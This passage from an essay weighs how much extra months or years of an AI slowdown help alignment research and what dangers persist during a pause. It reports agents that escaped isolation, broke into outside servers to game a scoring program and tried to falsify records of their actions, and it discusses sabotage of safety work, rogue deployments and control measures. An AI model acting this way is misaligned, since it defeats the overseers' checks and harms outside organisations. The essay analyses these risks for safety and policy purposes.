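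A billion systems at 100 times human speed would do 100 billion researcher-years of thinking in one calendar year, while Astral Codex Ten talks about investing a total of tens of billions of researcher-years in alignment. On those figures the thinking would be done within a year, so something else must account for the rest of Kokotajlo's few years. One possibility is the time needed for training. If each new design needs a three-month training run (an invented figure) and has to build on the results of the last, three years allow twelve designs, however many researchers work on them, while Alder's five-month pause allows only one.

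New designs may also cost more to run. Kokotajlo's example is a system that reasons in a form people can't read and is about five times more efficient than one that reasons in words. A developer that keeps the readable version will be at a disadvantage against rivals that use the more efficient one. A company could accept this disadvantage only if its competitors had to accept it too, which is one reason this programme belongs to Plan A.

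The most damaging objection is that this route could fail at the start. Kokotajlo reports that people at MIRI expect decision-makers to approve systems that only seem aligned, before the honest workforce exists. Those systems would then spend the years set aside for deeper research, and could be sabotaging it. Kokotajlo thinks people could get past this stage in a well-run Plan A, but overall he expects that the world won't solve these problems in time.

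He also accepts that there may be no robust solution, even with all this help, though he thinks there probably is one. If there isn't, Plan A allows governments to keep extending the pause. Astral Codex Ten notes that a method that provably works for superintelligence has to meet a higher standard than one for human-level systems, so a proof that is good enough for the latter would not finish the work.

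### Changing who does the research

The programmes described so far all use human researchers, AI systems or both. Two others would create more capable human researchers, so that people could check the work faster or do it themselves.

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. After the scan, scientists would have to reconstruct how the neurons connect, learn how each type of neuron behaves, and confirm that the running copy thinks like the original. An emulated person could work at AI speed, so others would not have to trust an AI system's judgement on questions that are hard to check. Greenblatt and Larsen consider this the most viable way to enhance people in the time available.

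In their roadmap, they estimate with very low confidence that emulation would succeed within three to five years of having pretty powerful AI. That assumes huge amounts of AI labour and a massive effort, possibly growing to trillions of dollars and using government powers to direct industry. They think this much support is somewhat unlikely. They call emulation very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C, largely because those plans provide little time.

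The benefit of emulation depends heavily on how much time remains after it arrives. Suppose AI can't speed up a fifth of the safety work, and three-quarters of that fifth is human checking while the rest is waiting for experiments. If AI does everything else 30 times faster, the work as a whole goes 4.4 times faster. If emulated people could also check results 30 times faster, only a twentieth of the work would stay slow, and the whole would go 12.2 times faster. The table assumes emulation arrives after four years, the middle of the roadmap's range. The other figures are invented.

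| Length of slowdown | Research-years without emulation | Research-years with emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 13 | 13 |
| 5 years | 22 | 30 |
| 10 years | 44 | 91 |

Emulation adds about a third to the total in a five-year slowdown and doubles it in a ten-year one. These totals overstate the benefit, because a project of that size would take AI labour and chips away from alignment unless someone funded it separately. If only a quarter of the labour moved for four years, and research output fell in proportion, a five-year slowdown would yield about 25 research-years instead of 30, which would erase most of the gain.

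Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that companies would invest in emulation, though they think it would be worth doing if companies were willing. They don't know how to tell whether it is promising enough to justify a huge investment, and they want researchers to work that out early.

Their other option, greatly enhancing the intelligence of living adults by biological means, is even more speculative. It would have to work on adults because people enhanced before birth couldn't do research for about twenty years, which is longer than any of the plans would last.

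### Which programmes would stay slow

Some of these programmes might not finish in any likely slowdown. Even Plan A would allow only a decade or two before the handoff, and Plan B far less. A theory that would take people a century seems infeasible under either plan. Some of these projects might also yield little until they were complete.

A field's past speed is a poor guide to its future speed, because AI labour would shorten some kinds of work far more than others. The table uses the speed-up formula to show how many calendar years a programme would take if AI were 30 times faster than people, for different values of f, the share of the work that AI can't speed up.

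| Years needed without AI | f = 0.05 | f = 0.2 | f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 10.3 |
| 50 | 4.1 | 11.3 | 25.8 |
| 100 | 8.2 | 22.7 | 51.7 |

A century of research could fit into ten years if AI could speed up nearly all of it, while a twenty-year programme would take slightly more than ten years if a large share of the work stayed slow. That share is probably small for proofs and ARC's technical problems, because a machine can score the results. It is probably large for emulation, which needs laboratories, scanners and biological experiments. For interpretability, it could go from large to small if researchers agreed on how to tell a right explanation from a wrong one.

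The theory of agents is the hardest programme to classify. It consists almost entirely of thinking, so trusted AI systems that were good at conceptual work could make it one of the fastest. But Greenblatt and Larsen worry most about whether AI will be capable enough at this kind of hard-to-check work. Until people can trust the systems, they would also have to judge nearly all of the work themselves, so its slow share could be close to one. The reply is therefore much stronger for a slowdown that has already produced honest systems than for its first year or two.

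The same calculation suggests spending effort before any slowdown on tasks that AI may not speed up much and that don't need human-level systems, such as choosing a measure for explanations, writing specifications, building prototypes and judging whether emulation is feasible. Some of this work would cost very little by the industry's standards. *Heuristic explanations* estimates that one to ten people work full-time on ARC's line of research, although *Returning to ARC* predicts that the centre will grow rapidly in the coming months.

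## Diminishing returns or thresholds: the shape of the benefit

Some alignment research helps a little more with each month of slowdown, while a proof or a brain emulation may be useless until it is finished. The value of an extra month depends on which kind of work decides the outcome. Let S(T) be the probability that alignment succeeds if the slowdown lasts T months, with everything else held fixed. If a takeover happens exactly when alignment fails, the takeover risk R(T) is 1 − S(T), and the next month is worth S(T + 1) − S(T).

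Nobody has measured how much any additional month of slowdown helps alignment work, so any estimate of the benefit's shape depends on assumptions about how much work alignment needs. Under different assumptions, the same month could be worth a lot, a little or nothing.

### Diminishing returns

Suppose people know so little about the difficulty of alignment that they can't guess even its order of magnitude. One way to express this is to give every doubling of the time needed the same probability. Between one month and 30 years (360 months) there are about 8.5 doublings, so each gets about 12%. A slowdown of T months covers log₂ T of them, which gives

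S(T) = log₂ T / log₂ 360 = ln T / ln 360

On this curve, Alder's five months give a 27% chance of success, a year gives 42%, five years 70% and ten years 81%. Each additional month adds roughly 17 percentage points divided by the number of months already elapsed. The seventh month adds ln(7/6) / ln 360, or 2.6 points, and the sixty-first adds only 0.3. Going from five years to ten adds 12 points, the same as going from one month to two.

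Owen Cotton-Barratt suggests this starting point in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, an essay for the Global Priorities Project. It applies only when people know that little about a problem's difficulty. As a rough test, no tenfold range of difficulty should hold more than about 30% of the probability, though he allows a looser limit. The example fails this test because one month to 30 years covers only about two and a half tenfold ranges, so each holds 39%. To pass, the range would have to run from one month to about 180 years, and the seventh month would then add 2.0 percentage points.

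Another reason to expect logarithmic returns is that planning often means searching a tree of possibilities that branches at every step. If looking one step further ahead triples the number of possibilities and every step is equally useful, then each tripling of effort gives the same gain. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* describes this case. It gives less weight to a more common explanation, that researchers pursue the best ideas first and ideas differ in promise by many orders of magnitude, because that explanation largely assumes its conclusion.

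If the logarithm is right, AI labour doesn't change the value of an extra month. When AI makes research four times faster, Alder's six months count as 24 research-months, and its chance of success rises from 30% to 54%. But a seventh month still increases the total by a sixth, from 24 research-months to 28, so it adds 2.6 percentage points, the same as without AI. AI labour would make each month of a slowdown more valuable, as many people expect, if the amount of work needed were fixed and known, but not when people are this uncertain about it.

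The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects the gains to fade faster. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the best policy under many settings of his models is to move quickly to human-level AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. According to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, a summary of his analysis, he thinks safety progress will come in a burst once researchers have real systems to study and test, then quickly slow down. This is an assumption, since nobody has done that work yet. Suppose each two months of the pause removed half of the remaining risk that research can remove (an invented rate). Six months would capture 88% of the possible benefit and a year 98%, whereas a year captures only 42% on the logarithmic curve. Both curves show diminishing returns, but a second year would add 12 points on the logarithmic curve and less than 2 on this one.

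The benefit of extra time also shrinks as the remaining risk falls. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, makes this point about when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives later, the world will know more and will probably face a lower risk of takeover, which leaves less risk for further work to reduce. The note doesn't discuss pauses, but a pause also can't remove more risk than remains.

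### Thresholds

A threshold project gives no benefit until it is complete. If alignment needs exactly 24 months of work, S is zero for 23 months and jumps to 100% in the 24th. A government that knew this would provide either the full two years or no time at all, and extending Alder's pause from five months to six would achieve nothing.

In practice nobody would know how long the project would take. Someone who thinks it will take between 13 and 36 months, with every length equally likely, will value each month in that range at about 4 points and the first year at nothing. Someone who can't rule out any length between one month and 30 years gets the logarithmic curve. So the curve could be smooth even if alignment were a single all-or-nothing project, because it averages over the possible thresholds. The 2.6 points for the seventh month would then mean a 2.6% chance that this month is decisive,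 and otherwise it would make no difference to the outcome.

The threshold returns when part of the work is predictable. Cotton-Barratt's example is a task of unknown difficulty that also includes 1,000 units of predictable work, so no estimate of the total can fall below 1,000, and many will lie just above it. Suppose alignment needs 12 months of predictable work, perhaps a fixed series of long training runs, and then between one month and 29 years more. The first 13 months of slowdown add nothing to the chance of success. The fourteenth adds 12 percentage points, and by month 18 the chance is 31%.

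A commenter on this kind of estimate uses the COVID vaccine to show how a logarithmic model can misvalue spending. At the start of the pandemic, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine. Going from $1 million to $2 million had no appreciable chance of solving the problem, because no vaccine could reach billions of people for that money. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion did have an appreciable chance, but a logarithmic model would have valued the two doublings equally.

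A company with a short lead should check its plans for steps that take a fixed minimum time. If a handoff requires a six-month test, a five-month pause is too short, however much AI labour the company has.

### Increasing returns

Early months can also make later ones more productive. Chen and colleagues' agents could try remedies quickly because people had already built the benchmarks, the training set-up and the monitor. If the work had stopped just before the first agent started, the preparation would have brought almost no benefit.

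Suppose Alder's tools improve so that its first month yields one research-month, its second two, its third three, and so on. Suppose too that alignment is equally likely to need any amount of work up to 100 research-months. Then the seventh month adds seven percentage points to the chance of success, and the twelfth adds twelve. The chance is 21% after six months and 78% after twelve, so the second six months add almost three times as much as the first six.

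This example depends on both a known upper limit on the difficulty and improving tools. If the difficulty is equally likely to lie in any doubling between one and 360 research-months, and Alder's output grows by 10% every month, the rising output roughly offsets the diminishing returns. After the first year, each month adds about two percentage points to the chance that the work is finished, until that chance reaches 100% in month 38.

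Mathematics may be another field where growing effort offsets diminishing returns. By one account, mathematicians prove a roughly constant percentage of open conjectures each year, although the number of mathematicians has grown roughly exponentially. A field can appear to progress steadily when each doubling of effort yields the same amount of progress and effort keeps doubling.

The effort can't keep doubling for long during a pause, because waiting and human checking cap Alder's speed-up. Once the tools are good, each month yields about the same amount of research, and the gain from each additional month begins to shrink. This is one way returns could increase for some months and then diminish for years.

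### Adding up many thresholds

Alignment probably consists of many problems, and the shape of the benefit curve depends on how they combine. For example, nine teams might each work on a different problem, with the problems taking 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 months and each solution removing the same amount of risk. The teams would solve four problems in the first year, a fifth in the second, a sixth in the third, a seventh in the sixth, and the last after more than 21 years. Each problem's benefit arrives all at once, but the total rises in steps that roughly follow the logarithm of time. With hundreds of problems, the steps would be too small to see.

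In *Part 4* (2015) of his series, Cotton-Barratt predicts this pattern for any field made up of many different, one-off problems, such as research, lobbying or industrial innovation. He finds support in data on drug approvals, falling costs as an industry gains experience, quality of life and the history of research. The successes in these data are useful on their own. A new drug helps patients even if the next ten drugs fail, but it isn't clear that solving one alignment problem helps if the others remain unsolved.

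Suppose three problems remain, and each has a 90% chance of causing a takeover if nobody solves it. The chance of avoiding a takeover is 0.1% now, 1% after one solution, 10% after two and 100% after all three, so the last solution accounts for 90 of the 100 points. If each problem had only a 5% chance of causing a takeover, the chance of avoiding one would start at 86% and rise by about five points with each solution. Each solution therefore adds a similar amount when unsolved problems are unlikely to cause a takeover, but almost all the benefit comes from the last solution when each problem probably would.

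People who disagree about alignment often disagree about the shape of this benefit. In one LessWrong exchange, a participant guessed that takeover risk would fall from 50% to 5% if developers did a very good job with large amounts of ordinary machine learning research. A critic replied that this was clearly false for every route to solving alignment the critic knew of. A participant answered by rejecting the idea that some body of work is necessary for "solving alignment". On that view, developers reduce risk by avoiding egregious misalignment, and then reduce it further by successfully handing work to AI systems. The critic was treating alignment as a problem that is either solved or unsolved, while the participant who answered was describing risk that falls by degrees.

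Another reader doubted the 90% reduction because the measures would tend to work or fail together. For example, ten independent measures that each removed a fifth of the remaining risk would cut it from 50% to about 5%. If all ten depended on the same assumption, which had an even chance of being true, the expected risk would fall only to about 28%.

The table shows how much the number of required problems matters. In the model behind it, a separate team works on each problem, the problems' difficulties are independent, and each difficulty is equally likely to lie in any doubling between one month and 30 years.

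| Length of slowdown | Chance of success, one problem | Chance of success, three problems that all need solving |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 30% | 3% |
| 1 year | 42% | 8% |
| 2 years | 54% | 16% |
| 5 years | 70% | 34% |
| 10 years | 81% | 54% |
| 20 years | 93% | 81% |

The three-problem column is the cube of the one-problem column. With three problems, doubling a slowdown from six months to a year adds five points, while doubling it from ten years to 20 adds 27. The monthly gain rises from 0.2 points in the second month to 0.8 in the seventh and eighth, then falls to 0.4 in the 61st.

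If k such problems all need solving, S(T) = (ln T / ln 360)^k, and the monthly gain is largest around month e^(k−1), which is about month 3 for two problems, month 7 for three, month 20 for four and month 55 for five. So even without better tools, returns can increase for months or years and still diminish over decades. If the difficulties are correlated, perhaps because one insight would solve several problems, the curve moves back towards the one-problem case.

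So we can't infer much about the whole curve from an estimate for one month. A seventh month worth about one point could be close to the most valuable month of a three-problem slowdown, or it could come after most of the available gain in a one-problem slowdown.

### Whether years differ in kind from months

On all the smooth curves so far, five years is better than five months only by degree. Kokotajlo argues for a sharper difference in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and gives four reasons why a few months will not be enough:

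- Some failures stay hidden because a scheming system conceals them, so developers lack fast and reliable feedback.
- The stops and restarts on the way to superintelligence add up, especially if the path includes several changes of paradigm.
- Safety measures can cost time as well as money. A car with seat belts and airbags costs more than one without, and Kokotajlo thinks that nobody can build an aligned superintelligence at the maximum possible speed.
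- Most things take more than three months. He expects that making a mind smarter than people that shares their values will probably take more than a year.

The last reason draws on work done at human speed, but AI labour could fit years of research into three months. This objection is weaker against the other reasons, which concern unnoticed failures and steps that must happen in sequence. However, those reasons show only that the work takes a long time, which fits a smooth curve as well as a jump. The case for a difference in kind rests on three changes that extra years would bring.

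Developers could repeat whole generations of training. Suppose one round of training and diagnosis takes three months, and Alder, not knowing how often a round succeeds, treats every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely. The chance of at least one success in n rounds is then n/(n + 1), which is 50% for one round, 67% for two and 95% for 20. Alder's five months allow one round. A sixth month would allow a second and add 17 points, the seventh and eighth would add nothing, and the twentieth round, at the end of the fifth year, would add a quarter of a point. An extra round therefore adds the most for a company that barely has time for it, and very little for a government with a decade. The calculation also assumes that Alder can recognise a failed round, which it can't if the failure is hidden.

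Different methods could also become available. Greenblatt and Larsen estimate, with low confidence, that whole brain emulation would take three to five years. That creates a threshold, since a two-year slowdown would end too early to use it. On the one-problem curve, about a third of cases are still unsolved after four years. If emulation solved a third of those (an invented share) and was equally likely to arrive in any month of the fourth or fifth year, it would add about 0.5 percentage points a month to the 0.35 from ordinary work. The monthly value would more than double for two years and then drop back. If the slowdown stopped after three years, most of the emulation work would be done but would yield none of this benefit.

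A slowdown could make alignment harder if less safe methods replace current ones in the meantime. Forethought points out that today's systems learn first from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to align, and that the later superintelligence arrives, the more likely it is to come from some other approach. Regulators could require developers to keep using the safer approach during a slowdown, but only if they knew which one it was.

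The third change is from hoping that the systems are aligned to having evidence that they are, and it gives the best support for a difference in kind. Suppose that after five months Alder's systems have a 70% chance of being aligned (an invented figure). If no test can distinguish aligned systems from misaligned ones, Alder hands off and accepts a 30% risk. With a reliable test and another year to spare, Alder hands off right away if the systems are aligned, and otherwise spends the year trying to fix them. If that works half the time, and Alder hands off at the end of the year regardless, the risk falls to 15%. With a reliable test but no spare time, an Alder that finds its systems are misaligned must either hand off anyway or let Birch overtake it. With a spare year but no test, Alder doesn't know whether anything needs fixing. Evidence and time are each worth much less without the other,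 and a slowdown of a few months may provide neither.

Greenblatt and Larsen concede much of this about their plan for short leads. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a reader's summary of the plan, quotes them as saying that it "doesn't ensure a high degree of safety", because so short a lead doesn't provide the resources for it. It is less certain whether several years would provide the evidence. Interpretability researchers still lack an agreed measure of a good explanation, and ARC's programme has no completion date. If those programmes fail, five years would bring more tests of the same kind, and the benefit would again differ only in degree from that of a shorter lead.

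Carlsmith thinks even limited or temporary success at restraining AI development can make a significant positive difference. This is right if separate solutions add up or if the decisive work might take only a few months, but mostly wrong if alignment is known to take at least several years.

### If alignment is easy, or very hard

Extra years of slowdown add little if a few months are enough. Anthropic argues, in its plan for repeated training and auditing, that existing methods can probably align early human-level systems without deep breakthroughs, at least under ideal circumstances. The methods it names are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, and Constitutional AI, which has an AI system judge answers against written principles.

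If Anthropic is right, S is already high after a few months and nearly flat after that. But the claim covers only the early systems, and a later step could still be hard. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* says that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but that future models are still very worrying. Its author would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 Anthropic model, would want on long reflection over what a median human would want, though the choice is close. Good behaviour today is evidence that S starts high for systems like today's, but only weak evidence about how long it will take to align their successors.

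The opposite view is that alignment is so hard that even years of slowdown barely help. The thirty-digit lock is the extreme example. People who hold this view usually conclude that the world needs much more time, with a halt lasting decades and perhaps smarter humans to do the research. They expect more time to help eventually, but almost all of the benefit would come after a longer slowdown than any of Plans A to E provides. A member of the AI Futures Project's team argued on LessWrong that giving up Plan A makes sense only if one believes a "very strong version" of the claim that current plans are doomed.

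A person unsure between these views can combine them. Suppose there is a 30% chance that three months are enough, a 30% chance that even 30 years are not, and a 40% chance that the time needed lies between three months and ten years, with every doubling equally likely. These figures are invented. The two extreme cases contribute nothing to the value of the seventh month, so only the middle 40% counts:

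0.4 × ln(7/6) / ln 40 = 1.7 percentage points

Each doubling of the slowdown's length adds 7.5 percentage points to the chance of success, so extending it from five months to ten years would add 34 points. The sixty-first month adds only 0.2 points. A pessimist who assigned only a 10% probability to the middle case would still expect the same extension to add about nine points.

The value of extra time depends on the probability that alignment will take more than a few months but can be solved within several years. Someone who is 90% sure that alignment is easy and someone who is 90% sure that it is very hard should value the seventh month equally, if both put the remaining 10% on this middle case. They will still disagree about much else, including whether to build the next system at all.

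Even a very long slowdown may not bring the risk close to zero. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% if something like Plan A happens, which is between Greenblatt's and Lifland's figures for takeover under that plan. On the one-problem curve, ten years leave a 19% chance of failure. The two figures are close only by coincidence, since the curve's 30-year upper limit was arbitrary. But the curve shows that the risk can still be this high after ten years even if alignment isn't a lock.

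### The missing survey

Asking people who have thought about the problem could narrow the range of curves. In a LessWrong discussion comparing a controlled takeoff with a shutdown, the AI Futures Project team member said the important curve was the "likelihood of alignment success" against the years of lead spent at takeoff. The team was trying to survey the thinkers it most respected on the question. The team member already believed that having years or decades of lead, rather than none, would substantially raise the chance of success.

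The project does not appear to have published any results. Lifland's estimates for the different plans are the closest substitute, but they come from one person, and the plans differ in many ways besides time. A February 2026 survey of 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and related fields found a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. It also covered the arrival date of human-level AI and the best use of resources, but not how much each additional month of slowdown would help.

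Averaging survey answers about the curve could hide thresholds. If one respondent thinks alignment needs four months, another a year and another six years, the average will rise gradually, although all three believe in a threshold. Publishing each person's curve would avoid this. It would also show how many respondents expect any benefit from a sixth month, which a question about years of lead could miss.

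The answers would be useful only if all respondents imagined the same slowdown, so they would need to know how capable the AI systems are, how much computing power goes to safety, and whether the leader keeps a reserve for after the handoff. By asking the people it most respects, the team could also favour those who already share its view of the problem. Including some of Plan A's critics at MIRI and some optimists at the AI companies would show whether the two groups disagree about the shape of the curve or only about where it starts to rise.

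## Dangers that continue while the slowdown holds

A pause at human level stops Alder's systems from getting smarter, but they keep running, because they do most of the alignment research. In any month of the pause, the systems could do something harmful or sabotage that research. People could also steal copies of them or use them for attacks. The slowdown itself can break down, because states leave agreements, hidden projects make progress, and computing gets cheaper.

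Most of these dangers would exist without a slowdown, and an unrestrained race would soon add worse ones. But a slowdown keeps AI at this level for longer, so people face these dangers for longer.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents had not reached human level when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the attack shows what systems somewhat below that level already do. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a test, run with reduced safeguards, of how well several models could attack software. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other. Without being told to, they got around both barriers and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, an application on another company's cloud, and Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained login credentials and some private data. By 19 July, agents had administrator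 access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

The agents were mostly trying to cheat. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Most agents had already gotten the right answer by cheating, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it, and many kept attacking, trying to get past that check. OpenAI's version of the program had no such check, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

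Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is only partly reassuring, because the July agents did serious damage without any plan to take over. Alder's pause would put its systems in similar conditions, with a great deal of time to work on hard problems, some of which may have no solution.

OpenAI was also slow to notice. An agent first sent another an unauthorised message on 12 May, during training. A team at the company saw some of this activity in late May, but the people who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know what it meant. The alert that led OpenAI to the agents came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported an attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Nearly ten weeks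 passed between the first message and the alert, almost half the length of Alder's pause.

OpenAI argues that better safeguards would have changed the outcome. Its current monitoring, which did not cover these tests in July, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. In a later test, the instructions and software that surround the models in ChatGPT cut their tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Both results come from OpenAI, which had by then improved a monitor using what it learned from the incident. They suggest that much of the danger is avoidable if developers apply the safeguards everywhere, including in tests where nobody expects trouble.

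### What independent reviewers concluded

OpenAI let two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) states that the investigators took no payment for the assessment. According to Greenblatt's summary, about 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. The agents also tried to falsify records of what they had done, but only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

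OpenAI limited the review to 7 to 13 July. The review did not cover the behaviour during training, the later break-in to OpenAI's cluster or the quality of the company's safeguards. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* complained about these limits, and that the reviewers could not run the internal model behind most of the activity. So the review is good evidence of what the agents did in one week, but provides little evidence of how often such behaviour arises or what would have made it worse.

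Anthropic also disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had already documented dozens of other cases across the major AI companies. It wants the companies to log every case and find out which "motives" drove the worst ones and how training produced them.

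METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The summary in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) treats it as plausible that some of these agents could have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working unsupervised and no person knows about it, and that they had some reason to try. A few hidden agents are far from a takeover, but a scheming system would probably want such a foothold before attempting one.

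In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo sees the July break-in as the moment when several known behaviours came together in one real event, and he expects future systems with longer-term goals to fail far more ambitiously. A slowdown might delay such systems. It also lets engineers build defences against systems that aren't changing. A barrier that holds against Alder's frozen systems in January should still hold in May, unless the systems use those five months to find a flaw that nobody knew about.

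### Sabotage of the safety work

Sabotaged research may go unnoticed, whereas a break-in usually leaves a victim who complains. The July review is a small example of how this could happen without any intent to deceive. The reviewers had about 1,300 transcripts and very little time, so they relied on AI systems to read them. This used roughly $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI paid for. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack, did most of the work.

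One transcript showed an agent submitting a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a harmless-sounding description. The AI system that analysed it didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and the reviewers called its account substantially misleading. When they had a second AI system check the first, it said the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. The reviewers saw no lying and had no specific evidence that either system had deliberately played down the deception. One reader pointed out that an AI reviewer could cause trouble just by leaning towards cooperation with other agents.

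Alder would face the same problem on a larger scale. The reviewers could settle a doubtful case by reading one transcript, but an expert might need weeks to check a subtly wrong argument about scheming. Another reader worried that the employees who answer a monitor's alarms might not notice agents working together. Each employee may be responsible for hundreds or thousands of agents and see only AI-written summaries, each of which might look innocent.

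Most of the harm from sabotage would come at the handoff, when people act on the research. A longer slowdown helps against sabotage or honest mistakes only if people spend some of it checking earlier results.

*A Short Summary of AI 2040* describes a harmful AI design getting through every safeguard as the most worrying failure. In Astral Codex Ten's description of Plan A, people and AI systems playing the part of misaligned ones would constantly try to break the security. Researchers would also build truly misaligned models under extreme isolation and measure their skill at hacking and at manipulating people, to check that models of that ability could not escape. If a system did make progress towards escaping, people would be ready to bargain with it. Alder could copy some of these defences, but far fewer outsiders would check its work.

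### Theft and misuse

A pause makes a stolen model more valuable because the copy stays level with the best systems in the world, whereas in a race it would be out of date within months.

According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a model's weights can take up terabytes, yet anyone with unthrottled access could copy them easily. Copying five terabytes out of a datacentre would take about 11 hours at one gigabit a second and about 25 years at 50 kilobits a second. Plan A therefore makes the connections out of its datacentres so slow that copying a model would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices on the way in and out.

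A 50-kilobit-per-second connection carries about a thousand words a second, which is plenty for a team of researchers but far too little for millions of customers. Alder uses half its chips to serve customers, so it would have to keep its best systems off the market to get the protection of such a limit. Plan A has a similar problem, because it also expects its systems to transform the economy.

Slow connections don't stop staff who have legitimate access. AI Frontiers reports that after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets, the US National Security Agency treated every employee as a possible risk, monitored them for unusual behaviour, and required two authorised people to approve sensitive actions. A company could adopt such rules during a pause, but they would slow the research it is racing to finish.

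People can also do harm with systems they obtain legally. OpenAI expects that many other models, some of them open-source, will soon match the abilities its agents showed in July, and that people may deliberately use them for attacks. Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models need about seven months to catch a leader that has stopped. If so, anyone could download systems as strong as Alder's frozen ones before a longer pause ended. *AI 2040* recommends against publishing the weights of the most capable models for this reason. A user can easily remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and *AI 2040* warns that terrorists could use one to design biological weapons, which are much easier to use than to defend against.

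### Agreements that collapse

Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement collapses. The START treaties between the United States and Russia limited nuclear weapons for a few decades, until Russia's war in Ukraine strained them and the last one expired in 2026. He says the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. *AI 2040* warns that even a well-run complete halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that the race would then restart under worse conditions.

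Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that Plan A's own analysis gives its agreement roughly a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Friedman's main objection is that inspection can only show whether a state is keeping its promises, and can't give it a reason to go on keeping them after its leaders, technology or relative power have changed.

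Plan A tries to make each country vulnerable to the other. China would build its new datacentres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the other side's forces could seize them, and each side would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. A critic of *AI 2040* objects that the plan doesn't explain how the two governments would settle disputes before reaching that point. In the scenario, they disagree in 2031 about a new training method, and their leaders shout, threaten and bargain until both ban it. The critic adds that radar can detect a missile launch, but governments would have to judge whether an AI project is dangerous from the opinions of experts who disagree. A false alarm could therefore destroy much of both economies. An *AI 2040* author answered that muddling through while each side can see all of the other's research would still be better than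 the present situation, and that the team would welcome a better procedure.

The danger also depends on what happens if the agreement collapses. *Article XV* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty for a halt would require a departing state to give up its chip clusters or permanently disable them, and would let the other members act against it if it pursued superintelligence. But a state that left in order to race would have the least reason to comply. Plan A builds many new datacentres during the slowdown, and Tom Davidson objects that this adds "dry tinder". If the rules broke down, the datacentres' owners could quickly use those chips to make AI more capable, and the restarted race would run faster than the one the agreement had stopped.

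### Hidden chips and cheaper computing

The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of the world's AI chips. Most are in datacentres too large to hide, and customer records would reveal many of the others. The team assumes that a cheating government would use the remaining 1.5% to build the most dangerous AI it could, and calculates that the government would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

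The table gives a rough calculation of how many years a hidden project would take to become dangerous, to show what such an estimate depends on. The invented assumptions are that the project becomes dangerous once its chips can do as much useful work as all the world's AI chips could when the agreement began, and that it gains no new chips but better algorithms keep raising what each chip can do. A project with 1.5% of the chips must then double its output per chip about six times.

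| Share of chips hidden | Output per chip doubles every 20 months | Every 12 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.1 | 6.1 | 4.0 |
| 5% | 7.2 | 4.3 | 2.9 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 3.3 | 2.2 |

If inspectors missed 5% of the chips instead of 1.5%, the danger would arrive about three years sooner at the slowest pace of improvement. If algorithms improved every eight months instead of every 20, it would arrive six years sooner. The pace of research therefore matters at least as much as the inspectors' success. Plan A aims to slow algorithmic progress, but it also requires companies to publish their algorithms, which a hidden project could read. The authors think only two months would separate AI that outperforms the top experts from superintelligence on their default path, so inspectors who found the project late might have little time to stop it.

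*Additional research for Plan A* reports that members of the team had different intuitions about hidden projects and "continue to have substantial uncertainty". The post also suggests a version of the plan that limits computing power instead of algorithms, which would be easier to enforce. Friedman doubts the 1.5% figure. The plan needs declarations and new equipment covering about 99% of AI computing power within roughly three years, and by the project's own assessment, some of the core verification work has not started or is behind schedule.

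As computing gets cheaper, even perfect inspectors would eventually be unable to enforce a slowdown. Alexander points out that a system that needs a city-sized datacentre today may later need only a university's computers, and nobody can search every university. He thinks this would become pressing within a few decades, so it matters for a very long halt but hardly for Alder.

### How a small monthly risk adds up

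Let h be the monthly hazard, the chance that a disaster happens or the slowdown collapses in any one month. If h stays the same, the chance that at least one such event happens within T months is

1 − (1 − h)^T

A hazard of 0.3% a month adds up to about 3.5% over a year and 30% over ten years. At 0.05% a month, the ten-year total is only about 6%. The table also includes monthly hazards of 1%, which is invented, and 0.54%, which matches the reported 48% chance that Plan A's agreement fails within ten years.

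| Monthly hazard | 5 months | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
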